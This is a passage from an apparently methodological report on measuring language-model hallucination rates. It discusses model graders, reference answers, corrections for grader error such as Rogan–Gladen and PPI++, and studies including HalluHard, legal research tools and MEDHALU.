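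A grader's good result on one task also doesn't carry over to another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and another model graded their work. Its marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee of experienced members and judges. Grading legal reasoning takes more judgment than comparing an answer with a short factual one.

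### What a reference answer adds

Without a reference, a grader has to supply the right answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) tested language models as graders of 1,200 AI-generated answers that people had already marked for correctness. The models graded poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people was high. A correct, human-written reference largely addresses this weakness, because the grader then only has to compare the answer with the reference.

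The quality of the reference also mattered. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with people when it had high-quality references than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written ones. Spending money on reference answers may therefore improve a test more than spending it on a larger grader.

Researchers don't always agree on what makes a reference good. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) test how well models write and edit long texts, with GPT-5.2 as the grader and professional human writing as the reference. Before finalizing the references, they compared each one blind with texts from three models and replaced it with a model's text whenever that was better, which happened in 10.5% of cases. This is reasonable in a test of writing, where the text readers prefer is arguably the better standard, but it would be risky in a test for hallucination, because readers may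 prefer a well-written but false text.

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that chatbot users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Although these users were not trained markers looking for errors, asking people whether an answer seems right is still a weak check on a model that states falsehoods fluently. The physicians who rated K-QA's answers may have made a related mistake when they gave the longer answers higher marks for correctness.

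Non-specialists can be useful markers when they have a reference answer. Two of the researchers behind the fire-safety study, neither with specialist legal training, marked a sample of GPT-4o's answers using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They agreed at a kappa of 0.88, higher than the physicians in K-QA. This agreement shows that they applied the official answers in the same way, but not that those answers were right.

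### How far people agree

Experts often differ in what they expect of an answer. For 285 randomly chosen cases in *ClinConsensus*, physicians from leading Chinese hospitals wrote their own responses, and a separate group of physicians marked them against the 30 criteria for each case. The responses met 34% of the criteria (2,904 of 8,550), or about 10 per case, and the middle half met between 6 and 14.

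The physicians could miss 66% of the criteria without making mistakes, since few doctors would cover 30 points unprompted. The cases were also harder to cover than usual, because Zheng and colleagues had removed those on which three leading models met more than half the criteria. The 11 models in the main test met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but GPT-5.1 marked their answers, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the physicians' 34%.

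When experts make mistakes in their marking, validation can rank graders in the wrong order. Suppose that a physician marks 90% of answers correctly. A perfect grader would agree with the physician on only 90% of them. A grader that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the physician's, would agree on 86%:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

If a physician grades 90% of answers correctly, a grader that made all the same judgments, including the mistakes, would agree with the physician 100% of the time but be right on only 90% of answers. A more accurate grader would get a lower validation score because it would disagree with some of the physician's mistakes. Measuring agreement with one person can therefore show that a grader is bad, but it can't show that the grader is better than that person.

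Several markers who discuss their disagreements produce a better standard, but discussion doesn't remove mistakes they all make. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that people may struggle to assess long or complex answers, and that graders trained on people's marks inherit their biases. In the Helsinki study, the best graders also disagreed with the annotator more often on long answers. Some of those disagreements may have come from the annotator's mistakes.

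Validation also depends on which people do the marking. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested this with SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) had rated each summary on four qualities. The quality closest to hallucination was consistency, meaning whether the facts in a summary match the article. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 then rated the same summaries.

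| Ratings of consistency compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Grader and experts | 0.605 |
| Grader and crowdworkers | 0.025 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.006 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.628 |

The grader would have seemed fairly good to a researcher who had hired only the experts, and useless to one who had hired only the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they were not rating at random. But their ratings varied mainly with the article and hardly at all with which of the 16 systems had written the summary, so they were of little use for comparing systems. Narayanan points out that both panels would have passed the usual test, which is whether a panel's members agree.

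The paper's title overstates the result. When Narayanan replaced the smallest version of Qwen2.5 with the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, so agreement depends on the grader as well as the panel. The claim in the text, that it depends on the two together, is more defensible. Expertise may not fully explain the gap between the experts and the crowdworkers, because the experts rated the summaries in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. The evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models, but it is reason enough for researchers to report who marked the sample and under what conditions whenever they publish a figure for agreement with people.

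### Google's AI Overviews

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used model grading on a much larger scale to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, the researchers submitted 3,611 questions to Google from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, and obtained 3,474 usable overviews. GPT-4.1 marked these against 41,180 criteria that physicians had written for the individual questions.

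Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. About 70% specify what a good response should include, such as a statement that antibiotics do not treat viral infections (7 points). The other 30% describe inaccurate or misleading claims, such as advice to take a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose (−8 points).

The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. An overview could miss accuracy points by omitting something, so the remaining 45.8% is not the share of claims that were false. For some overviews, the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, and 22.2% of those overviews contained it. This is the closest figure to a hallucination rate, and it is worrying for a service with billions of users, but it isn't the rate for all overviews and it excludes false claims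 that the physicians had not anticipated.

Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the pages each overview cited supported its statements. HallOumi, an open program that compares a claim with a source, could check 12,175 statements. After correcting for the program's errors, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. This fits the distinction between faithfulness and factual correctness, since an overview can faithfully repeat a poor source or state a medical fact that its cited page doesn't contain.

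The reliability of the accuracy figures depends on how well GPT-4.1 grades. On 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded, its macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. For a verdict such as "criterion met", an F1 score combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well just by always choosing the more common verdict.

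GPT-4.1 therefore predicted a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician did. This supports using it in place of a single physician, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the physicians. Neither score is close to 1. The examples came from HealthBench's earlier grading of other systems' answers, so the test measured how well GPT-4.1 grades HealthBench answers in general. The study's own coders had no clinical expertise, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-4.1 grades AI Overviews equally well.

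Macro-F1 also can't be used to correct the 22.2%, because it doesn't separate false alarms from misses. The researchers could correct the result for cited sources because they had marked 100 statements by hand. HallOumi's labels matched theirs on 81. In 16 of the 19 mismatches, the researchers had marked the statement as supported by a source and HallOumi had marked it as unsupported, so the program was too strict.

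### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The fire-safety study gives enough detail to work through such a correction. Chae and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of the two human markers. The table shows each combination of verdicts as a percentage of all the answers.

| GPT-4o's verdict | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
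| Incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The grader and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers, and the table implies a kappa of 0.74, a little above the 0.72 that GPT-5.4 reached in the Helsinki study. This grader passes validation by the usual standards. Yet it marked 37.9% of the answers wrong, while people marked 28.0% wrong. Some of these answers may have been incomplete rather than false, so neither figure is strictly a hallucination rate, but the same arithmetic applies to hallucination rates.

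The correction needs the grader's detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate among the sound answers:

detection rate = 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.968

false-alarm rate = 10.8 / 72.0 = 0.150

The error rate that the grader reports is the sum of the wrong answers it detects and the sound ones it flags by mistake:

reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

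Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.379 − 0.150) / (0.968 − 0.150) = 0.280, or 28.0%

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as graders. Recovering 28% only confirms the arithmetic, because both rates came from the same answers. The correction is useful for answers that nobody has marked by hand.

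Chae and colleagues gave several models the legal texts they needed and had GPT-4o grade the answers. It marked 41.0% of its own answers and 82.1% of Qwen3-8B's as wrong. If its detection and false-alarm rates were the same for both models, correcting for grading errors would change these figures to 31.8% and 82.0%, widening the gap from 41 to 50 percentage points. The uncorrected figures understate GPT-4o's lead because it gave more correct answers, which the grader could mistakenly mark as wrong.

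As with faulty reference answers, the distortion is much worse for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that 3% of a model's answers are wrong and that the same grader marks 1,000 of them. It flags about 29 of the 30 wrong answers and about 145 of the 970 correct ones. The reported error rate is about 17%, nearly six times the true rate, and five out of six flagged answers are false alarms. A model that made no mistakes would still have a reported error rate of 15%.

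A grader can also make a model look better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This grader understates the error rate when more than a quarter of the answers are wrong, and overstates it when fewer are. The fire-safety grader accepts few wrong answers but rejects many correct ones, so it overstates the error rate until 82% of the answers are wrong. It would therefore make almost any model look worse than it is.

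The correction also adds uncertainty, because researchers have to estimate the two rates from a limited number of human marks. Suppose people had marked 200 answers and found the percentages in the table. Applying Lee and colleagues' formula to the 1,000 answers from the model with a 3% error rate gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 10%. If people instead marked 200 of the new model's answers directly and found six wrong, the interval would be about 1% to 6%, so the same amount of human work would give a better estimate without the grader. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader is more precise than people alone, and it is not when the model's error rate is very low and the grader raises many false alarms.

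A grader like this one is more useful for deciding which answers people should read. It flags about 174 of the 1,000 answers, and people who checked those would find 29 of the 30 wrong answers and remove all the false alarms. They should also check a random sample of the answers the grader passed, because its detection rate may be lower for the new model.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the grader's detection and false-alarm rates on one set of answers also apply to another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid for new answers if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. In practice, verdicts may also depend on an answer's length, style or amount of detail.

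The fire-safety grader's false alarms mostly occurred when the official answer was short and the model had given more specific details, so a model that writes longer answers could easily cause more of them. Suppose the false-alarm rate for a new model is 20% and its true error rate is still 3%. The grader then reports an error rate of 22.3%, and a correction that assumes a 15% false-alarm rate gives 8.9%, which looks plausible but is about three times the true rate. If the new model writes briefly and the false-alarm rate falls to 10%, the same correction gives −2.9%, which is clearly wrong because an error rate can't be negative.

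*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much graders vary in this way. Two graders marked two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice set MMLU. The table gives Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
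|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the differences in how well the graders marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers were small enough to be chance. In biology, both graders were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, and Mistral Large did barely better than guessing on those. When Fiedler applied the rates measured on one model's answers to both models, a biology comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Correcting a grader's figures can therefore do more harm than leaving them alone.

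A poor grader makes this problem worse because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J. For a model with a 3% error rate, a 5-percentage-point mistake in the false-alarm rate shifts the corrected result by about 6 points if J is 0.82, but by about 24 points if J is 0.2. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking that the values are similar before using one correction for all of them. Even then, a small remaining difference can determine which of two nearly tied models ranks higher.

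The safer method is to have people mark some answers from every model in the comparison. PPI++, a technique that Fiedler also tested, starts with the error rate that people found in a model's sample. It then adjusts this rate according to how the grader's rate on the model's full set of answers differs from its rate on the sample. The estimate rests on human marks, and the grader mainly makes it more precise. In Fiedler's simulations, the intervals contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time, even when the grader's quality differed between the models. The method costs more because human marks for one model can't be reused for another.

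*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a correction that can let the grader's quality vary by type of answer. In a hallucination test, for example, researchers could estimate the grader's error rates separately for short and long answers, which would address the main cause of false alarms in the fire-safety study. Each group would need enough human-marked answers.

Researchers can also test in advance how reliably a grader marks answers from new models. Zheng and colleagues trained a second grader, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts about answers from 12 models, then tested it on 82,500 verdicts about answers from 11 others. This is closer to real use than testing it on more answers from the same 12, because a benchmark soon has to grade models released after its grader was validated. Researchers should report the results for each model separately, since a good average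 can hide unreliable grading of one model's answers.

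## Fabrications the reference does not mention

A grader that compares texts perfectly can still miss an invented study, such as the 2014 trial by Harland and Voss in the scurvy example, if it counts only contradictions with the reference. Requiring the reference to support every claim catches the trial but also rejects the true detail about James Lind.

### Why a better comparison would not help

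Harland and Voss never ran their trial. If they had, the expert could still have written the same three statements, because a short explanation of scurvy need not mention the trial, and the model could have given the same answer. Any rule that uses only the two texts would therefore give the same verdict whether or not the trial took place. The correct verdict depends on whether it did, so the rule must be wrong in one of the two cases.

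A knowledgeable grader may still suspect that the trial is fabricated, perhaps because the *Journal of Maritime Nutrition* sounds unfamiliar, but that suspicion comes from the grader's own knowledge of journals, not from the reference.

The exception is a complete reference. If the question is which countries have won the men's football World Cup and the expert lists them all, any other country in the model's answer is wrong. Few open questions have such a list. Monperrus could judge every claim about his own life because he was, in effect, a complete reference, but no doctor can list every study of scurvy that a model might invent.

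If the reference itself is correct, a comparison does give a range for the share of false claims in an answer:

contradicted claims / all claims ≤ true share ≤ (contradicted + unmentioned claims) / all claims

The range is 25% to 75% for the scurvy answer, and it widens as answers get longer. Suppose a reference has eight statements, about the average in K-QA, and a model repeats all eight correctly, contradicts none and then adds more claims.

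| Claims in the answer | Supported | Unmentioned | Possible share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0–20% |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 0–60% |
| 40 | 8 | 32 | 0–80% |

The last row is plausible, since GPT-5's answers in *ThReadMed-QA* were about six times as long as the physicians'. A longer reference would narrow the range, but experts would have to write it, and most of the extra statements would cover things a given model never mentions.

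### Looking for evidence outside the reference

A grader can catch fabrications the reference does not mention by checking each claim against other sources. The grader first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For example, "It found that one orange a day is enough" has to become "A 2014 trial by Harland and Voss found that one orange a day prevents scurvy" so that the grader can look it up. The grader then searches for evidence about each claim and decides whether the evidence supports it.

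The expert's answer can still save work. In the scurvy example, the grader can check (a) and (b) against the reference and has to search only for Lind and for Harland and Voss. Histories of medicine confirm the claim about Lind. The grader finds neither the Harland and Voss paper nor the journal cited for it, which is strong evidence of invention because journals are recorded in library catalogues. A failed search for an unpublished hospital report would be much weaker evidence.

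Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of this method in *FActScore*. They split model-written biographies into short facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. This works well only for subjects that Wikipedia covers thoroughly, because a true fact missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported. The score also measures only whether the claims are right, so a model can raise its score by writing less and keeping to safe facts.

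The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, checks claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia. It came out in 2024 with LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. For each claim, a language model writes five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that SAFE reads only the snippets on the results page and never opens the linked pages. It may therefore reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

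Recent models make few errors on either test. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of seven of its models, the lowest rates are 3.7% on FActScore and below 1% on LongFact. With web access, the lowest FActScore rate is 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. These are good results for well-documented subjects, but they leave little room to measure further progress and don't show how a model would do on subjects that few web pages cover.

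### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues, mainly at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, built a harder test with 950 opening questions. Legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines have 250 questions each, and programming has 200. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations. The other half come from papers with between 5 and 30, which a model is less likely to have learned well. GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions, and experts reviewed all 950.

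The model under test answers an opening question and then two follow-ups, for three answers in total. A second language model generates the follow-ups one at a time, each based on the conversation so far. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

The grader is a set of programs built around GPT-5-mini, and it works as follows.

1. It extracts claims that have both a source and some content attributed to that source.
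2. It searches the web for up to five rounds and stops earlier if it has enough evidence.
3. It opens promising pages, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It gives two verdicts, one on whether the source exists as cited and one on whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either.

The second verdict sets this test apart. In one example, a model cited SimpleQA, the quiz of short facts, and described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but the claim failed because SimpleQA's designers had required answers that do not change over time.

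To check the grader, two postgraduate students independently extracted and judged more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the verdicts about content. The grader agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, and SAFE agreed with it on 81.8%. That is a difference of about seven claims in 120, which is encouraging but limited evidence that opening the full sources produces better verdicts.

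In the table, the hallucination rate for programming is the percentage of answers that contain an invented package, function or installation command. For the other subjects, it is the percentage of claims that failed, so the average combines percentages of answers with percentages of claims.

| Model | Research | Medical | Legal | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
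| GPT-5.2, thinking | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, web search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 88.6 | 88.1 | 55.7 | 74.6 | 76.8 |

All these models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. Still, the rates are far higher than the roughly 1% that GPT-5 models reached on LongFact.

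Much of the difference comes from what each test counts. Fan and colleagues fail a claim if its source supports only part of it, so a sentence with three correct details and one unsupported detail counts as a hallucination. They also fail a true claim that cites the wrong source. A rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean 30% of what the model wrote was false. In terms of the two formal criteria, their test is a faithfulness test in which the model chooses its own references.

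This method also misses false claims that have no citation, because the grader never judges them. In the scurvy answer, the grader would check the trial by Harland and Voss and fail it, but would skip the false claim that the body makes vitamin C. Comparing the answer with the expert's easily catches that error. Because the two methods find different errors, a study that has the resources for both should use both.

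Web search helped less with legal questions than with research and medicine. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate fell by about 12 percentage points, while GPT-5.2's rose by 2, a change small enough to be chance. Reasoning before answering made a larger difference for GPT-5.2. Without reasoning, 46.4% of its legal claims failed, compared with 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% however much effort it used. More effort also produced more claims and more sources, which gives a model more opportunities to be wrong.

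In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose with each follow-up question. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that about 4% to 20% of the incorrect research references in a first answer appeared again later. Most did not, so other causes probably contribute. For example, follow-up questions may ask for more specific details. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

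### A real source is not enough

Checking whether a source exists mostly means looking it up. Court decisions have a volume and page number, and most journal articles have an identifier that leads to a single record. A program can check thousands of these, so it is especially regrettable that invented references got past reviewers at NeurIPS.

The lookup still needs a rule for near misses. In Fan and colleagues' study, the legal version of the grader's prompt requires an exact match, so a real case cited with the wrong year fails just as an invented one does. That standard is reasonable for a court filing, but researchers studying fabrication should separate the two errors, because a reader with the wrong year can still find the real case.

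Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder, because somebody has to read the source. In the published results for research questions, every claim with a faulty reference counts as a hallucination. Subtracting those claims from the total number of hallucinations therefore gives the number of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Model | Faulty reference (%) | Real source, unsupported claim (%) | Total (%) |
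|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

For GPT-5.2, web search removed most of the faulty references but hardly changed the share of claims that misdescribed a real source. A test that checked only whether sources exist would have shown a fall from 28% to 6% but not detected the misdescriptions, which were the larger problem.

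Claude improved on both counts, perhaps partly because of the sources it cited. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude used more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that cites an encyclopedia page it has read will pass more often than one that cites a paper it knows only from the abstract, though a specialist might prefer the paper.

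Medical answers have the same weakness. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Stanford used a program to compare each statement in a model's answer with the source it cited, in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were unsupported even with web search, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. In September 2026, the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported an even smaller share of the statements that cited them. The systems and questions differ too much to show a trend, but both tools had real web pages to draw on.

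### Legal research tools

Lawyers have particular reason to care whether a real source also supports the claim it is cited for. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial products that search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model. The products' makers had advertised this design as a solution to hallucination. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had said that it cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

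The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered their plan before running the test, so they could not adjust the criteria to the results. They asked the three products and GPT-4 the questions, then checked the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave an accurate but irrelevant reply, or made correct claims without citing anything.

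Under this definition, an answer in the scurvy example with only the true, uncited detail about James Lind would be incomplete. Adding the trial by Harland and Voss would make it a hallucination.

The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues report that Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two, which puts those two at about 17%. The remaining figures in the table come from subtraction, and the last column excludes incomplete answers.

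| Tool | Accurate (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated, of complete answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | about 17 | about 18 | about 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | about 33 | about 25 | about 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23 | about 17 | over 60 | over 42 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. When it did give one, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool.

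Tools that work from a legal database can also make very different kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist, which a grader could quickly discover by checking the rules. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The case is real and did set out that test, so the answer would pass a check on whether the source exists and probably one on whether it supports the claim. A grader would also have to check whether the decision is still good law. With an expert's reference answer written after 2022, the grader would catch the error at once because the two answers would contradict each other.

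Ask Practical Law AI received a question with the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, when she had joined it. The tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. Reference answers can also cover this kind of error if the expert includes the correction as a statement.

The companies have had time to improve these products, so the percentages may not describe what they sell now. The nearest later test is the legal part of HalluHard, which took most of its questions from Magesh and colleagues. About a third of the legal claims failed even for the best models with web search, so the questions were still hard for good models at the end of 2025. That figure can't be compared directly with the 33% for Westlaw's tool, because it is a share of claims and the Westlaw figure is a share of answers. HalluHard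 also tested general-purpose models without access to a commercial legal database, so it can't show whether the specialised tools have improved.

### How many fabrications do graders notice?

Checking every claim against full sources is slow, and many studies instead have someone read the answer and decide whether any of it is false. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared how well doctors, laypeople and language models do this with health questions.

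The researchers started with 2,077 questions that already had expert answers. For most of the questions, they showed GPT-3.5 the question and the correct answer and asked it to write a plausible but incorrect one. The resulting set had 1,539 answers with a planted error (74%) and 538 without. Thirty people with medical degrees and thirty with no medical background then judged a sample of 500. Three people from each group read each answer, and each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, or 2.4 minutes per answer. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did the same task. None of the evaluators received a reference answer.

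The table gives macro-F1, which averages the scores for hallucinated and sound answers. HealthQA contains short questions based on articles from a health website. LiveQA has longer questions from the public, and MedicationQA is mainly about drugs.

| Evaluator | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
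| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Doctors did best on all three sets, and GPT-4 did worse than laypeople on two. These scores don't distinguish missed hallucinations from sound answers wrongly flagged. The study also reports overall accuracy and the average of two rates: the share of hallucinated answers that an evaluator detected and the share of sound answers that the evaluator passed. If about 75% of the HealthQA answers in the test had a planted error, as in the full set, one can estimate both rates from these figures.

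| Evaluator on HealthQA | Hallucinated answers detected | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 78% | 10% |
| Laypeople | 59% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-4 with an expert's reasons | 99% | 73% |

GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted errors. Even the doctors missed about one in five.

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Agarwal and colleagues asked the experts how they had reached their verdicts and added their reasons to the prompt. GPT-4's macro-F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.64, which the researchers present as a clear improvement. However, GPT-4 went from missing half of the hallucinated answers to flagging nearly every answer, including most of the sound ones. The method also saves experts little time, because they have to explain what is wrong with each answer.

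The study also reports a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels. Kappa can't be higher than the plain share of agreement, and the experts' accuracy was at most 81%, so the two results can't be based on the same verdicts. The study also counts evasive answers as hallucinations. For example, a reply about hydrogen peroxide in a damaged ear that only urges care and warns of harm is unhelpful but contains nothing invented. About a third of the planted errors belong to this category. The prompt defined it as deviating from the correct answer, but the graders had no correct answer to compare with.

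The models are also old. Monperrus found that newer ones did much better with the known errors in his biography, though this is weak evidence about medicine. The experts' explanations are probably the most lasting result of the medical study. The experts drew on their own knowledge and looked things up in trusted sources such as UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, and the NHS website.

### A citation the grader could not check

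In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) collected about 82,000 false claims and gave them to three models, with and without made-up attributions such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that". GPT-4.1 then judged whether each response was hallucinated, without internet access to look anything up.

Mistral-7B generated the claim that the *Wall Street Journal* reports that the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, play only in California. According to the researchers, the newspaper had published no such article. The claim about the team is also false, because it plays away games in other states. GPT-4.1 missed both errors and marked the response as free of hallucination, on the grounds that the team plays its home games in California.

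Mao and colleagues conclude that the grader took the citation to be real because it was plausible. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 was following their instructions, which were to judge the claim and disregard any citation it couldn't verify. The reason it gave doesn't mention the newspaper. The example is still a useful warning that a grader told to ignore citations it can't verify will let invented ones through whenever the claim itself seems acceptable, though a single example can't show how often that happens.

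In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini's measured hallucination rate rose from 24.0% for bare claims to 63.6% with a random attribution and 61.0% with one that suited the subject. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 34.6% to 53.3% and 45.8%, respectively. These figures are for small, dated models, and they depend on a grader that was right 75.2% of the time on another hallucination test. They also don't reflect whether the models' own citations were real, since the grader couldn't check them.

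### What planted errors can and cannot show

In both studies, the researchers planted the errors themselves. Planting errors lets researchers know where each one is without paying someone to find it, so they can measure how many a grader misses. That is difficult with natural answers, because people often miss the same errors that graders miss. Planting also allows clean comparisons. Mao and colleagues could present the same false claim with and without a citation, so the difference between the two results came from the citation.

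A planted set can't be used to measure how often models hallucinate, though. The 74% in the medical study is a design choice, and it also affects how the results look. Someone who flagged every LiveQA answer without reading it would have been right about 71% of the time, while the doctors' accuracy was 59%. Accuracy on a set like this is therefore close to meaningless, so the researchers were right to report macro-F1 as well.

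Planted errors also may not resemble the ones that models make unprompted. GPT-3.5 had the correct answer when it wrote the false one, and some of the false answers are crude, such as one that blames pneumonia mainly on cold air and dairy products. A current model is unlikely to make that mistake, and a grader that catches it may still miss an invented percentage attributed to a real trial.

Natural errors tend to occur where a model lacks knowledge. A grader trained on much the same text may lack the same knowledge and so fail to recognise the error. A planted error that contradicts common knowledge doesn't reproduce this problem.

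In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers that did not exist and others, worded the same way, about real but obscure ones. The models declined more often when the item was fictional and gave more false answers when it was real. The researchers think this happens because the training data usually contains some trace of an obscure painting, which is enough to prompt a guess. The results suggest that a test made up only of fictional items would make models look more cautious than they are with the obscure facts that experts often ask about.

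Planted errors are most useful for testing the grader before the main study begins. Researchers could take real answers that experts have already checked and insert the kinds of fabrication they expect, such as a non-existent trial, a real trial with an altered result, or an overruled case. A grader that misses most of these is not fit to look for fabrications that occur without planting. Even if the grader catches them, people should still trace the citations in a random sample of the answers it passes.

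## Turning marks into a hallucination rate

After correcting for the grader's mistakes, researchers still have to decide what to divide the number of wrong answers by. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Model B gets 30 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 60.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30% | 10% |
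| Attempted questions | 33% | 25% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 75% | 14% |
| Claims | 7% | 5% |

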